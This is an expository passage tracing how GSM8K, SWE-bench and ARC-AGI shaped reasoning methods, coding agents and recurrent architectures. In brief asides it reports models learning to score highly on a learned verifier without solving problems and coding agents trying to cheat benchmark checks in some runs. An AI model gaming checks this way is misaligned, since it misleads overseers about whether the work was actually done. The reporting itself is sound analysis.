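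A month or two after GSM8K came out, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues published the same idea in *Show Your Work* (2021) under the name "scratchpad". The failures they cite are GPT-3's trouble adding numbers of more than three digits and language models' inability to predict what a short program will do when it runs. To add 29 and 57, their model writes that 9 and 7 make 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2, 5 and 1 make 8. On small programs written for the test, the scratchpad raised fine-tuned accuracy from 20% to 41.5%.

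They identified a fault in the architecture. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does the same amount of computation before answering an easy sum as a hard one. They knew of architectures that could adjust their own computation time, but chose to "modify the *task design*" instead so they could keep using existing models. Each token the model writes gives it another pass through its layers, so writing more gives it more computation.

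### Checking each step

Cobbe and colleagues had noticed that labelling solutions by their final answers rewards some that reach the right answer by luck. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues instead collected 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. A verifier trained on these judgements picked better solutions than one trained on final answers, and the resulting system solved 78% of a sample of problems from MATH.

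Several members of the team had worked on GSM8K, but they now used the harder test. They said they were concerned that even the best models still regularly made logical mistakes and that human feedback is expensive. By 2023, models already scored so high on GSM8K that it left little room to show which kind of feedback was better. In a DeepMind comparison on GSM8K the year before, step-level and answer-level feedback had led to similar numbers of correct final answers.

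Paying people to check 800,000 steps is slow, so later researchers looked for ways to avoid it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Math-Shepherd, a method that scores a step by having a model finish the solution from that point several times. The score is the share of attempts that reach the correct answer, so the method requires a known answer but no human to read the steps. If six of eight attempts succeed after the second step but only one of eight after the third, the error is probably in the third step.

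### Training on checkable answers

A known answer can also serve as a reward. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model attempts a problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In early 2024 DeepSeek introduced a way to compare each attempt's reward with the rewards of the other attempts at the same problem:

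$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward. When a program checks the answers, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the kennel example, with four right answers out of ten, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Each right attempt therefore gets 1.22 and each wrong one gets −0.82. If all ten are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero by convention and the model learns nothing.

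DeepSeek first used this formula on problems from GSM8K and MATH, with rewards from a learned verifier instead of a program that checks answers. The GSM8K score rose from about 83% to 88%. GSM8K was useful here as a source of training problems, much as ImageNet had been as a source of training images.

OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first widely known model trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning. OpenAI said in the announcement that leading models already did too well on GSM8K and MATH for those tests to separate them, so it turned to a harder target, AIME, a competition for American high school students. The earlier GPT-4o averaged 12% on AIME, and o1 averaged 74%.

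DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025, with a published method. In an experimental version called R1-Zero, reinforcement learning alone raised the AIME score from 15.6% to 71.0%. Training changed the parameters of DeepSeek's existing language model but not its architecture. The rewards came mainly from fixed rules that checked mathematical answers and ran code against tests. DeepSeek no longer used a learned verifier, because a model can learn to get high scores from one without solving the problem. Cobbe and colleagues had seen a mild form of this in 2021, when too many attempts made their verifier less reliable.

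Ease of checking seems the best explanation for why this kind of training began with mathematics and code, since a failure is much easier to train away if a program can recognise success. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can check it instantly. Essays are at least as common a use of language models, and models write many bad ones, but nobody can grade an essay by comparing two numbers.

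Step-by-step reasoning is now used far beyond school arithmetic. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt (Quanta Magazine, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026).

### Looped Transformers

The strongest evidence that reasoning problems have led to a new architecture is the looped, or recurrent-depth, Transformer. It passes its internal numbers through the same layers many times before it produces a token, so it can do more computation without writing anything down. *LoopCD* (2026) gives the formula, which in simplified form is

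$$H = S_{\text{out}}\Big(\underbrace{S \circ S \circ \dots \circ S}_{d\ \text{times}}\big(S_{\text{in}}(X)\big)\Big)$$

where $X$ is the input, $S_{\text{in}}$ and $S_{\text{out}}$ are ordinary stacks of layers, and $S$ is the stack that repeats. Huginn, a model from 2025, has two layers at each end and four in the loop, which it usually runs 32 times. It stores parameters for 8 layers but performs the computation of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2, or 132.

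This fixes the limitation that Nye and colleagues had identified by changing the architecture. But the design is older than GSM8K. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) traces it to the Universal Transformer of 2018. Its designers had in mind a failure of ordinary Transformers, which could not copy strings longer than those they had trained on. Copying strings is a toy task, like the ones behind H3 and Mamba.

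Recent designers mostly give efficiency as their motive. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, note that written reasoning works but is slow because the model has to produce it token by token. Their model instead updates a fixed number of hidden steps in parallel, over repeated passes. With 3 billion parameters, it matched a model that writes out its reasoning, and it finished the reasoning 2.5 to 6.9 times faster. They trained each hidden step to match a step from a written solution, so their method both relies on the success of chain-of-thought reasoning and responds to its slowness.

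*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics* also cites efficiency as a reason for hidden reasoning, and adds that it may suit abstract problems better and that people often think before they speak. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) presents it as a way to avoid putting every intermediate step into words, and points to small looped models that solve Sudoku and mazes. None of these motives is a poor score on GSM8K.

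It is also unclear whether looped models will replace ordinary ones. Developers have begun to build general-purpose language models this way, but *Solve the Loop* (2026) reports that they remain fragile and difficult to train. It cites an estimate that training one can take as much computation as training an ordinary model ten times its size. Developers have little reason to accept these drawbacks if they can get more reasoning from a standard Transformer by letting it write more.

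### Whether the scores were real

GSM8K is public, so its problems and answers have ended up in the text that models train on. If models had simply memorised them, the methods above would have repaired little. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI tested this with GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems written to match the originals in style and difficulty. In the revised paper, some model families scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models showed almost no drop. Memorisation had therefore inflated some scores, but it can't explain a rise from 35% to over 90%.

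Later that year, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, a harsher test that turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and changed the names and numbers. Most models scored somewhat lower on the new versions. The team then added an irrelevant remark to each problem, for example that five of the kiwis someone had picked were rather small. Many models subtracted those five from the total. Scores fell by up to 65 points, and even an early version of o1 lost more than 17. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning from their training data.

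Desi Ivanova and two other researchers replied that most of the drops from changing names and numbers were too small to distinguish from chance, and that the templates often produced larger numbers, which made the arithmetic harder. The drops from adding irrelevant remarks are harder to dismiss. They show that the models were easily misled, though a schoolchild who has learned that every number in a word problem matters might make the same mistake. The smaller drop for o1 also suggests that training can reduce the weakness.

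By 2025, many of the remaining errors on GSM8K came from the benchmark rather than the models. Cobbe and colleagues had estimated that under 2% of problems had serious faults, but warned that more might have subtle ones. To create GSM8K-Platinum, researchers at MIT reviewed the 1,319 problems in the original test set, removed 110, mostly for ambiguity, and corrected 10 answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had each made 45 errors on the original, but made 2 and 17 respectively on the cleaned version. Anyone looking for a new architecture to fix the last few per cent of errors would have been responding largely to faults in the benchmark.

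### Verdict

GSM8K contributed more to the verifier than to any other method. Cobbe and colleagues designed the benchmark to expose a failure and the verifier to fix it, and the improvement was large. Another group was ranking solutions to word problems at the same time, so a similar method would have appeared without GSM8K.

Chain-of-thought prompting fails the precedence test as a response to GSM8K, because GPT-3 users had been doing much the same since 2020, including in a text adventure game. Wei and colleagues gave their motive as large models' general weakness at reasoning, with GSM8K as one example among several. The method fits that weakness well, since the benefit disappeared when the model wrote the steps after the answer. GSM8K did far more for the method's adoption, because a record score on a well-known test persuaded researchers when the earlier examples had not.

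Reinforcement learning on checkable answers came about more because the answers could be checked than because of any one benchmark. An earlier method, which used a learned verifier, trained on GSM8K problems, and harder tests became the goal once GSM8K was nearly solved. Looped Transformers do change the architecture, but they began with toy tasks in 2018, and researchers returned to them mainly because written reasoning is slow. Failures on GSM8K led researchers to develop new training methods and scaffolds while keeping the Transformer, which turned out to be good enough.

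## SWE-bench and coding agents

SWE-bench, which tests whether language models can repair real software, came out in October 2023. The best model tested at the time solved about one task in fifty. Researchers first responded with scaffolds that let a model search through code, edit it and run it. Within about a year they were also training models on tasks made in much the same way as the benchmark's, but neither response changed the models' architecture.

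### How a task works

On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, users report bugs or request features in posts called issues, and programmers submit solutions as pull requests. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, short programs that check whether the code behaves correctly. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and dropped any pull request for which no test went from failing to passing. The remaining 2,294 became the benchmark's tasks.

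One SWE-bench task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The issue is that Django's login code queries the database even when there is no username to look up. The model gets the text of the issue and the whole repository as it stood before the fix, and has to write a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add. The programmer who fixed the bug made the function stop early if the username or password was missing, but the model isn't shown that fix or the tests. It succeeds only if the tests for the bug now pass and the tests for everything else (a median of 51 per task) still do.

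The fixes are usually small but hard to find. The average repository has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, and the average fix changes 33 lines.

### The 2023 baseline

No model could read a whole repository at once, so Jimenez and colleagues used BM25, a standard search formula that ranks files by the words they share with the issue. They gave each model as many of the top files as would fit, and it had to write its patch in a single attempt, without running any code. Anthropic's Claude 2 did best, resolving 1.96% of the issues.

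Bad search results were part of the problem. With room for 27,000 tokens, BM25 missed every relevant file in almost half the tasks. With room for 50,000, it found more of them, but Claude 2's score fell to 1.22%, apparently because the model also received more irrelevant code. Jimenez and colleagues then supplied exactly the files the programmers had changed, and the score rose to 4.8%. When they also hid everything in those files more than 15 lines from a change, it reached 5.9%.

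Finding and presenting the code better could therefore triple the score, but Claude 2 still failed 94% of the tasks even when it was told where to look. Some of the remaining failures were clerical. In the ordinary setting, the patching program rejected more than half of Claude 2's patches because they did not match the code they were meant to change. A human programmer would have seen the error message and tried again.

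### SWE-agent

Seven months later, most of the same team published *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), a scaffold that gave the model that chance. The model writes a short thought and a command, the scaffold runs the command and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits a patch.

A model can do this with an ordinary Linux shell, the text window in which programmers type commands. But the shell has no simple command for changing a few lines in the middle of a file, and it gives no warning after a bad edit. Yang and colleagues therefore added commands designed for a language model. The search commands list at most 50 matches and prompt the model to narrow its query if there are more. A viewer shows 100 lines of a file at a time. The edit command replaces a range of lines and displays the result, but rejects any change that introduces a syntax error. To save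 space, the scaffold also shortens every output except the last five to a single line.

With SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 12.47% of the issues, compared with 1.31% when it had only the BM25 results. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 simpler tasks, it scored 2.7% with BM25, 11.0% with a plain shell and 18.0% with SWE-agent. Letting the model act and see the results therefore raised its score at least as much as the special commands did. The paper's introduction reports a larger gain over the shell, 10.7 points, but it compares SWE-agent, which had a worked example to follow, with a shell agent that had none.

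The team also changed one part of the interface at a time.

| Version of SWE-agent | Resolved on SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search results shown one by one | 12.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| All earlier outputs kept in full | 15.0% |

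On 300 tasks, a score of 18% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so some of the smaller drops may be due to chance, but the edit command clearly mattered. The oddest result is that the model did worse with a search tool modelled on those in human code editors than with no search tool at all. It tended to step through every match until it used up its budget or context window.

Yang and colleagues designed these commands by watching the agent fail on SWE-bench's development tasks and working out why. The design came from benchmark failures about as directly as any in machine learning, though it was a set of text commands rather than a model architecture.

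### Agentless and the hundred-line agent

Two months later, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked in *Agentless* whether the model needed to make its own decisions. Their program takes every issue through the same steps. The model picks out suspicious files from a list of the repository's files, then narrows the search using an outline of those files, and finally the code of the functions most likely to contain the bug. It then writes 40 candidate patches and some tests that try to reproduce the bug. The program discards patches that do badly on the tests and submits the most common of the rest.

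Using GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite at $0.70 an issue, while SWE-agent resolved 18.3% at $2.53. Much of the search problem that had looked hard in 2023 turned out to be easy. Given only the file names, GPT-4o correctly identified the files to change 79% of the time, for about two cents. The scores are not fully comparable, because Agentless chose among 40 patches and SWE-agent submitted the result of one run. Even so, Agentless cost less, and OpenAI adopted it to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and o1.

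The ranking did not last. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* that SWE-bench Lite leaves out tasks that require editing more than one file. When Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried Agentless on larger repairs in *SWE-Bench Pro*, it had difficulty with several files at once and scored so low that they used SWE-agent instead. SWE-bench Lite's creators had removed multi-file tasks to make the benchmark easier, which partly explains why it favoured Agentless.

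Newer models then made most of the scaffolding unnecessary. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) lists scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks. With GPT-4o, Agentless scored 38.8% and SWE-agent scored 23.0%. SWE-agent's score rose from 33.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 58.2% with its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a larger gain than switching from SWE-agent to Agentless gave with GPT-4o.

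In 2025 the SWE-agent team released mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code and no tools except a shell. With Claude Sonnet 4 it resolved 65% of Verified, about five points less than Anthropic had reported for the same model with a private scaffold. With later models it resolved more than 74%. On PyPI's *mini-swe-agent* page, the developers write that much of their earlier work on tools and interfaces "is not needed at all" now that models are more capable. GPT-4 Turbo had reached only 11% with a plain shell, but a shell was enough for a model with more training, because that training had removed the weakness that SWE-agent's commands made up for.

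### Whether SWE-bench led to coding agents

Agents of this type are older than SWE-bench. SWE-agent's alternation of thoughts and commands comes from ReAct (2022), whose co-inventor Shunyu Yao worked on both SWE-bench and SWE-agent. The plain-shell agent was adapted from InterCode, which some of the same people had published a few months before the benchmark. Jimenez and colleagues mention agents that "reason and act in code" as one possible approach to their tasks. According to the SWE-bench website, however, they mainly wanted to compare language models, and they later set up a separate ranking in which every model uses mini-SWE-agent.

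Companies had their own reasons to build coding agents. Since 2022, GitHub had been selling Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition Labs announced Devin, an "AI software engineer", and advertised it with a SWE-bench score of nearly 14%. Xia and colleagues say that Devin inspired the many agents that followed. *Agentic AI Software Engineers* (2025) instead describes several academic agents, including SWE-agent, as parallel developments. This seems more likely for SWE-agent, since its paper came out only two months after Devin's announcement.

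SWE-bench gave these companies a way to show that their products worked. All eight systems that beat Agentless in Xia and colleagues' comparison were closed-source, and most of their makers published only the finished patches, so outsiders could learn little about how the systems worked. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) studied 178 entries on two of the leaderboards and found that most came from industry, including small start-ups. A 2026 update, *What's in a Benchmark?*, counted 212 entries from 77 submitters. Companies would have wanted to sell automated programmers even without a benchmark, but they might have found it harder to tell which ones worked.

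### From scaffolds to training

Most early agents relied on models such as GPT-4 that outsiders could not retrain, so academic researchers could improve only the scaffold. Pan and colleagues attributed this to a lack of suitable training material. SWE-bench came with 19,000 training examples, but these contained only finished fixes, with no working copy of the software in which a model could try out changes.

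SWE-Gym ran SWE-bench's own collection and checking scripts on other repositories. Setting up the software took about 200 hours of human work and produced 2,438 tasks. SWE-Gym had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt some of these, kept 491 successful runs, and trained an open model with 32 billion parameters to imitate them. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. A verifier, trained like the one for GSM8K to pick the best of several attempts, raised it to 32.0%.

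Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, avoided the labour of setting up software by not running any. They gave Meta's Llama 3 an issue and the relevant files, and rewarded it for writing a patch that resembled the programmer's. The reward is −1 for a patch in the wrong format and otherwise

$$R = \frac{2M}{T}$$

where $M$ is the number of characters that match, in order, and $T$ is the total number of characters in the two patches. If the model's patch has 300 characters, the programmer's has 500 and 280 of them match, the reward is 560/800, or 0.7. This is a crude measure, since a correct fix written in an unusual way earns little and a nearly identical patch with one fatal typing error earns almost full marks. It worked anyway. The model resolved 41.0% of Verified, though it wrote 500 patches per issue to choose from, and it also improved at mathematics and general language tasks.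 The team gives DeepSeek-R1's success with reinforcement learning as the prompt for the work.

SWE-smith reversed SWE-bench's procedure. Yang, Lieret and colleagues got the current version of a project running and then added bugs to it, rather than finding old bugs and rebuilding the software around each one. They had a language model rewrite functions badly, deleted loops and conditions automatically, or undid old pull requests, and kept every change that made a test fail. This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one person's time. After it was trained to imitate 5,016 successful runs on such tasks, an open model the same size as SWE-Gym's resolved 40.2% of Verified, up from about 7%. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that training on more tasks from real repositories raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 22.0% to 64.0%.

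SWE-bench's method for building tasks had thus become a way to produce training data. All three earlier projects excluded SWE-bench's 12 repositories, so they did not train on the test itself. The method was valuable because it showed how to turn the work of thousands of programmers into problems that a computer can check. But a model trained on tasks so similar to the test may improve more at the test than at programming in general. Pan and colleagues found that existing models did worse on SWE-Gym than on SWE-bench, and suggested that both models and scaffolds might be overfitted to SWE-bench, although SWE-Gym's tasks also seem to be harder.

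### Flawed tests and remembered answers

OpenAI published the Verified set in August 2024 because some of the original tasks were vague or had tests that rejected correct fixes. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company wanted to track how well its models could act autonomously as part of assessing their risks. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each one, and OpenAI kept 500.

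Eighteen months later, OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model could not solve reliably. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests call a new function by a name that the issue never mentions, so a correct fix fails unless the model happens to choose the same name. In another, the tests cover three bugs, but the issue describes only one.

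That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve those fairly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, so the apparent stall came partly from flaws in the benchmark, as did the last few errors on GSM8K.

Some models also got past the faults because they had memorised the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them mentioned a parameter it had learned from Django's release notes. When OpenAI quoted part of the issue about the missing username, GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce another Django fix from the task's identifier alone, and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from Astropy, an astronomy project, word for word. Jimenez and colleagues had checked for memorisation in 2023 and found little sign of it, since Claude 2 did about as well on issues resolved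 after the start of that year as on older ones. By 2026 the tasks had been public for over two years, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, the set on which Agentless had done badly. Deng and colleagues at Scale AI built it from 1,865 tasks in 41 repositories. The average fix covers 107 lines in four files, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in Verified need only one or two lines. To discourage companies from training on the tasks, the team bought private code from start-ups and took public code only from projects whose licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it on the same terms. In September 2025, the top score was 43.6% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the private ones. Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 42.7% of the public tasks and 9.1% of the private ones. Memorised public code might explain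 some of that gap, but the private projects may simply be harder. The licences were only a partial deterrent, since OpenAI found some memorised material in Pro too, though much less than in Verified.

Those scores are more than a year old. Models have improved a great deal since, but newer tests are still hard for them. In Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), published in September, Claude Fable 5.1 had the best result on private company code, at 38.8%, but the test has only ten tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 much longer tasks, and leading agents solved fewer than 30% of them in June. Agents tried to cheat the checks in 13.8% of the runs.

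### Longer inputs and the architecture

Coding agents put a heavy load on attention, so they might be expected to have changed model architecture by now. Runs in *SWE-Marathon* average 27.2 million tokens. Totals like this usually count the history again at every step, so the text itself is much shorter. If a run has 200 steps that each add 1,000 tokens, and the model receives the full history at each step, the total is about 20 million tokens, but the history never exceeds 200,000, which is still a very long input for attention.

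Nothing in the work on SWE-bench shows that failures on the benchmark led to a new architecture. SWE-agent dealt with long histories by shortening old outputs, and Agentless by showing the model only small pieces of code. SWE-Gym, SWE-RL and SWE-smith all retrained existing Transformers. Work on more efficient attention was well under way by 2020, three years before SWE-bench, and the designers of hybrid models were concerned with recall and the computation that long inputs require in general. Coding agents have probably made companies keener to adopt such models, since they are now a major source of long inputs. Showing that coding agents prompted a particular design would require a statement from its designers or evidence that it first appeared in a coding model.

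### Verdict

Coding agents in general fail the precedence test because ReAct and InterCode came before SWE-bench. SWE-agent's special commands pass it. They also do well on motive and fit, since the team designed them by studying failures on the benchmark and showed that removing them lowered the score. On the counterfactual test, Copilot and Devin suggest that companies would have built coding agents without SWE-bench. SWE-agent's commands might never have existed without the benchmark, but hardly anyone needed them within about a year.

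SWE-bench had a more lasting influence on training. SWE-Gym used its scripts and SWE-smith reversed its method, and both teams were responding to open models' poor performance on such tasks. Reinforcement learning would probably have been applied to software without SWE-bench, because programmers write tests anyway and DeepSeek-R1 had already shown that checkable rewards were effective.

SWE-bench had a strong but erratic influence on which approaches succeeded. It favoured Agentless on single-file repairs and later gave higher scores to models that had seen the answers. Its greatest effect was on adoption, because it gave companies a score to advertise. There is no good evidence that it led to any change in architecture.

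## ARC-AGI, a benchmark built to provoke new designs

ARC-AGI is a collection of visual puzzles that most people find easy. The people who run it want to push researchers towards new ideas, whereas SWE-bench was meant mainly for comparing language models. This makes ARC-AGI the closest the field has come to a deliberate experiment in using benchmark failures to steer research. The puzzles prompted some new architectures, including two much-discussed small ones in 2025, but the systems that eventually solved most of the puzzles were large language models with more training, more computation and better scaffolds.

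### What the puzzles are for

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill at one task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise that skill as much as they like by adding training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. The puzzles, originally called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus and now ARC-AGI-1, are his attempt to measure this. They require only knowledge close to what people are born with, such as the idea of an object.

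Each puzzle demonstrates a rule with two or three pairs of coloured grids. In a simple example, the input grid shows several red shapes on a black background, and the output grid is the same except that the largest shape is blue. The solver then gets a new input with different shapes and has two attempts to produce the whole output grid with every square correct. The next puzzle might be about extending a line until it hits a wall, so knowing the previous rule is little help.

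Since 2024 Chollet and others have run the ARC Prize, an annual contest whose website carries the slogan "New ideas still needed". Entries run offline on puzzles that the organisers keep secret, and a score of 85% wins a Grand Prize. The organisers also give awards for papers, and in 2026 they added mid-contest prizes that they say "exist to inspire people to try new ideas".

### Program search and test-time training

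Language models did very badly on ARC-AGI at first. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024). Models grew enormously over those four years, so this is good evidence that size and ordinary pretraining were not enough to do well on the benchmark.

*ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organisers' report, explains that the best entries used program search until 2024. The designer writes a list of simple operations, such as rotating the grid or cropping it to one shape, and a computer tries combinations until one turns every demonstration input into its output. It then applies that combination to the test input. Longer programs are hard to find because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 100 operations, there are 100 million possible four-step programs. A brute-force search won the first contest, in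 2020, with a score of 20%.

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had a language model write and revise candidate programs for solving the puzzles. This reduced the search because the model tends to propose plausible programs. The method scored 42% on a leaderboard that allowed commercial models. It was a scaffold around a language model that had no special training on the puzzles.

Test-time training did better still. A pretrained model normally uses the same parameters for every problem, but this approach briefly retrains it on each puzzle. The method in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), by Ekin Akyürek and colleagues, hides one demonstration's output and trains the model to predict it from the others. Three demonstrations give three practice puzzles, and applying the eight rotations and reflections of a square to each makes 24. The model trains on these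 before answering the real question.

| System | Main method | ARC-AGI-1 score | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 winner | Brute-force program search | 20% | Private |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | Language model writes programs | 42% | Public leaderboard |
| Akyürek and colleagues, 2024 | Test-time training | 47.5% | Semi-private |
| The ARChitects, 2024 | Test-time training | 53.5% | Private |
| MindsAI, 2024 | Test-time training | 55.5% | Private |
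| OpenAI's o3, 2024, limited computation | Trained reasoning | 75.7% | Semi-private |
| OpenAI's o3, 2024, 172 times as much | Trained reasoning | 87.5% | Semi-private |

MindsAI had brought test-time training to ARC in 2023. The contest evidently helped the technique spread, because *ARC Prize 2024* credits the team with inspiring many others, even though it did not share its 2024 code. But Akyürek and colleagues trace the general idea to 1992 work on "local learning" and to a 2020 method that adjusts an image classifier to unfamiliar pictures. The technique is also a training method rather than an architecture, and it works with an ordinary Transformer.

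### o3

In December 2024, OpenAI announced the result for o3, a successor to its reasoning model o1. Chollet called it a "surprising and important step-function increase" and said the model could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model could.

o3 was expensive to run. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) reports that the cheaper setting solved 82.8% of 400 public puzzles at a total cost of $6,677, or about $17 a puzzle. If the price rose in line with computation, the more accurate setting would have cost about $2,900 a puzzle.

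OpenAI had also trained o3 on ARC's public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, but it means that better reasoning may not explain all of the jump from GPT-4o's 5%. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that o3 had a new architecture.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) did have a new design. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that HRM solved 40.3% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles with only 27 million parameters, no pretraining and about 1,000 training puzzles. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger model, scored 34.5%. HRM came from Sapient Intelligence, a small company in Singapore, and posts about it soon had more than 4 million views.

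Wang and colleagues gave the Transformer's fixed number of layers, not failure on ARC, as the reason for their design. The same limitation had led others to scratchpads and looped Transformers. They called chain-of-thought reasoning a "crutch" and wanted a network that could do long computations internally. They modeled its structure on the brain, where some regions work quickly on details while others change slowly and guide them.

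HRM therefore has a fast module and a slow one, each a four-layer Transformer with its own state:

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L, z_H, x) \ \ (T \text{ times}), \qquad \text{then} \quad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H, z_L)$$

Here $x$ is the puzzle, $z_L$ is the state of the fast module and $z_H$ that of the slow one. The fast module updates its state several times while the slow state stays the same. The slow module then updates once, which gives the fast module a new starting point. The state of a recurrent network tends to settle after a few steps, so further steps change almost nothing. Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid this common problem.

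In practice $T$ is 2 and the cycle runs twice, so one pass involves six runs of a four-layer module. An outer loop repeats the pass up to 16 times, each starting from the previous pass's final states, for a total of up to 384 layers of computation. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct grid and adjusts the parameters after every pass.

Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with a plain Transformer of the same size, which scored 21.0%. But HRM had the two modules as well as the outer loop, so the comparison can't show which was responsible for the difference.

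### The ablation

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* first confirmed that HRM worked on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32% at $1.48 per puzzle. To separate the effect of the two modules from that of the outer loop, the ARC Prize team then replaced the modules with an ordinary Transformer with the same number of parameters, keeping everything else, including the outer loop. The Transformer came within about 5 points of HRM without any tuning, and with a single pass the two did equally well. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

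The outer loop mattered much more. Allowing a second pass raised accuracy by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled accuracy. Most of this benefit came from using the loop during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but allowed only one when answering beat a model trained with a single pass by more than 15 points. The loop is partly an architectural feature, because it feeds the network's state back into itself, but this result suggests it helped mainly as a training method.

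The team also found that when HRM answers a puzzle, it receives only the test input and a code identifying the puzzle, not the demonstrations. It must have learned during training which rule belongs to that code, so it can't attempt any puzzle whose demonstrations were not in its training data. When the team trained it only on the demonstrations from the 400 evaluation puzzles, leaving out 560 other puzzles, accuracy fell only from 41% to 31%. In effect, HRM was doing test-time training without a pretrained model.

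None of this invalidates the 32% score, which is remarkable for such a small network, but the component the model is named after contributed little to it.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, kept the outer loop and simplified nearly everything else. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has a single network with two layers. It keeps a current answer $y$ and a set of working notes $z$, and updates them in turn:

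$$z \leftarrow f(x, y, z) \ \ (6 \text{ times}), \qquad \text{then} \quad y \leftarrow f(y, z)$$

One network can do both jobs because it receives the puzzle $x$ as input only when it is updating the notes. Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung in Montreal, argues that HRM had been doing the same thing. HRM's slow state can be decoded into a grid that is its current answer, so explaining why it has two states doesn't require a hierarchy or a theory of the brain.

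TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 with 7 million parameters, about a quarter as many as HRM. Jolicoeur-Martineau tested the changes from HRM one at a time on very hard Sudoku puzzles.

| Version | Sudoku accuracy |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for notes and answer | 82.4% |
| Four layers, fewer repetitions | 79.5% |
| One state for both notes and answer | 71.9% |
| Gradients through the last two steps only, as in HRM | 56.5% |
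| HRM | 55.0% |

The most important change in training was to calculate gradients through a full round of updates. To save memory, HRM had calculated them through only the last two of the six module runs in a pass, on the theory that the states would have settled by then. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that they had not. With HRM's shortcut put back, TRM lost nearly all its lead. The smaller network probably helped because a larger one would overfit the only 1,000 training puzzles available.

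TRM needs more computation than its size suggests. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that reusing parameters reduces their number but not the amount of computation. Training on ARC took about three days on four high-end processors. TRM also answers 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and takes the most common result. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) found that this voting procedure accounts for a substantial part of its score.

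A later result casts more doubt on the architecture. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small, ordinary Transformer trained from scratch on the training puzzles and the demonstrations of the evaluation puzzles. It matched TRM's score after an hour and a half on one gaming processor. HRM and TRM had shown that a tiny network trained directly on the puzzles could do surprisingly well, but the network seems to have needed neither hierarchy nor recursion.

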